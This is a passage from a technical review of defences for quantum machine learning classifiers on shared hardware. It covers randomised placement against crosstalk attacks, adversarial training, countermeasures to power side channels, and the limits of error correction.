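Randomised placement makes it harder for an attacker to choose the right neighbour or recognise the victim's gate pattern. Gicev and colleagues review a study of neutral-atom machines by Sharma and colleagues, in which moving circuits raised the fidelity of the victim's result from about 0.875 to 0.995. For a classifier, the provider could change the placement and timing between batches of shots. A disturbance designed for one encoding gate would affect different gates in different batches, so it would act more like random noise.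 It could still lower accuracy but would be much less likely to produce the label the attacker chose.

Owners can also make the model itself less sensitive through adversarial training or Lipschitz regularisation. Brügmann and colleagues list three defences against power measurements: decoy pulses, random variations in power use and electronics that draw constant power.

Error correction may eventually hide small disturbances, but Debus and colleagues warn that attackers could target it too. Many error-correction schemes assume that errors on different qubits are independent, but crosstalk makes them occur together. In one simulation that Gicev and colleagues cite, always-on crosstalk between superconducting qubits raised one type of error in the corrected qubits by about 60%.
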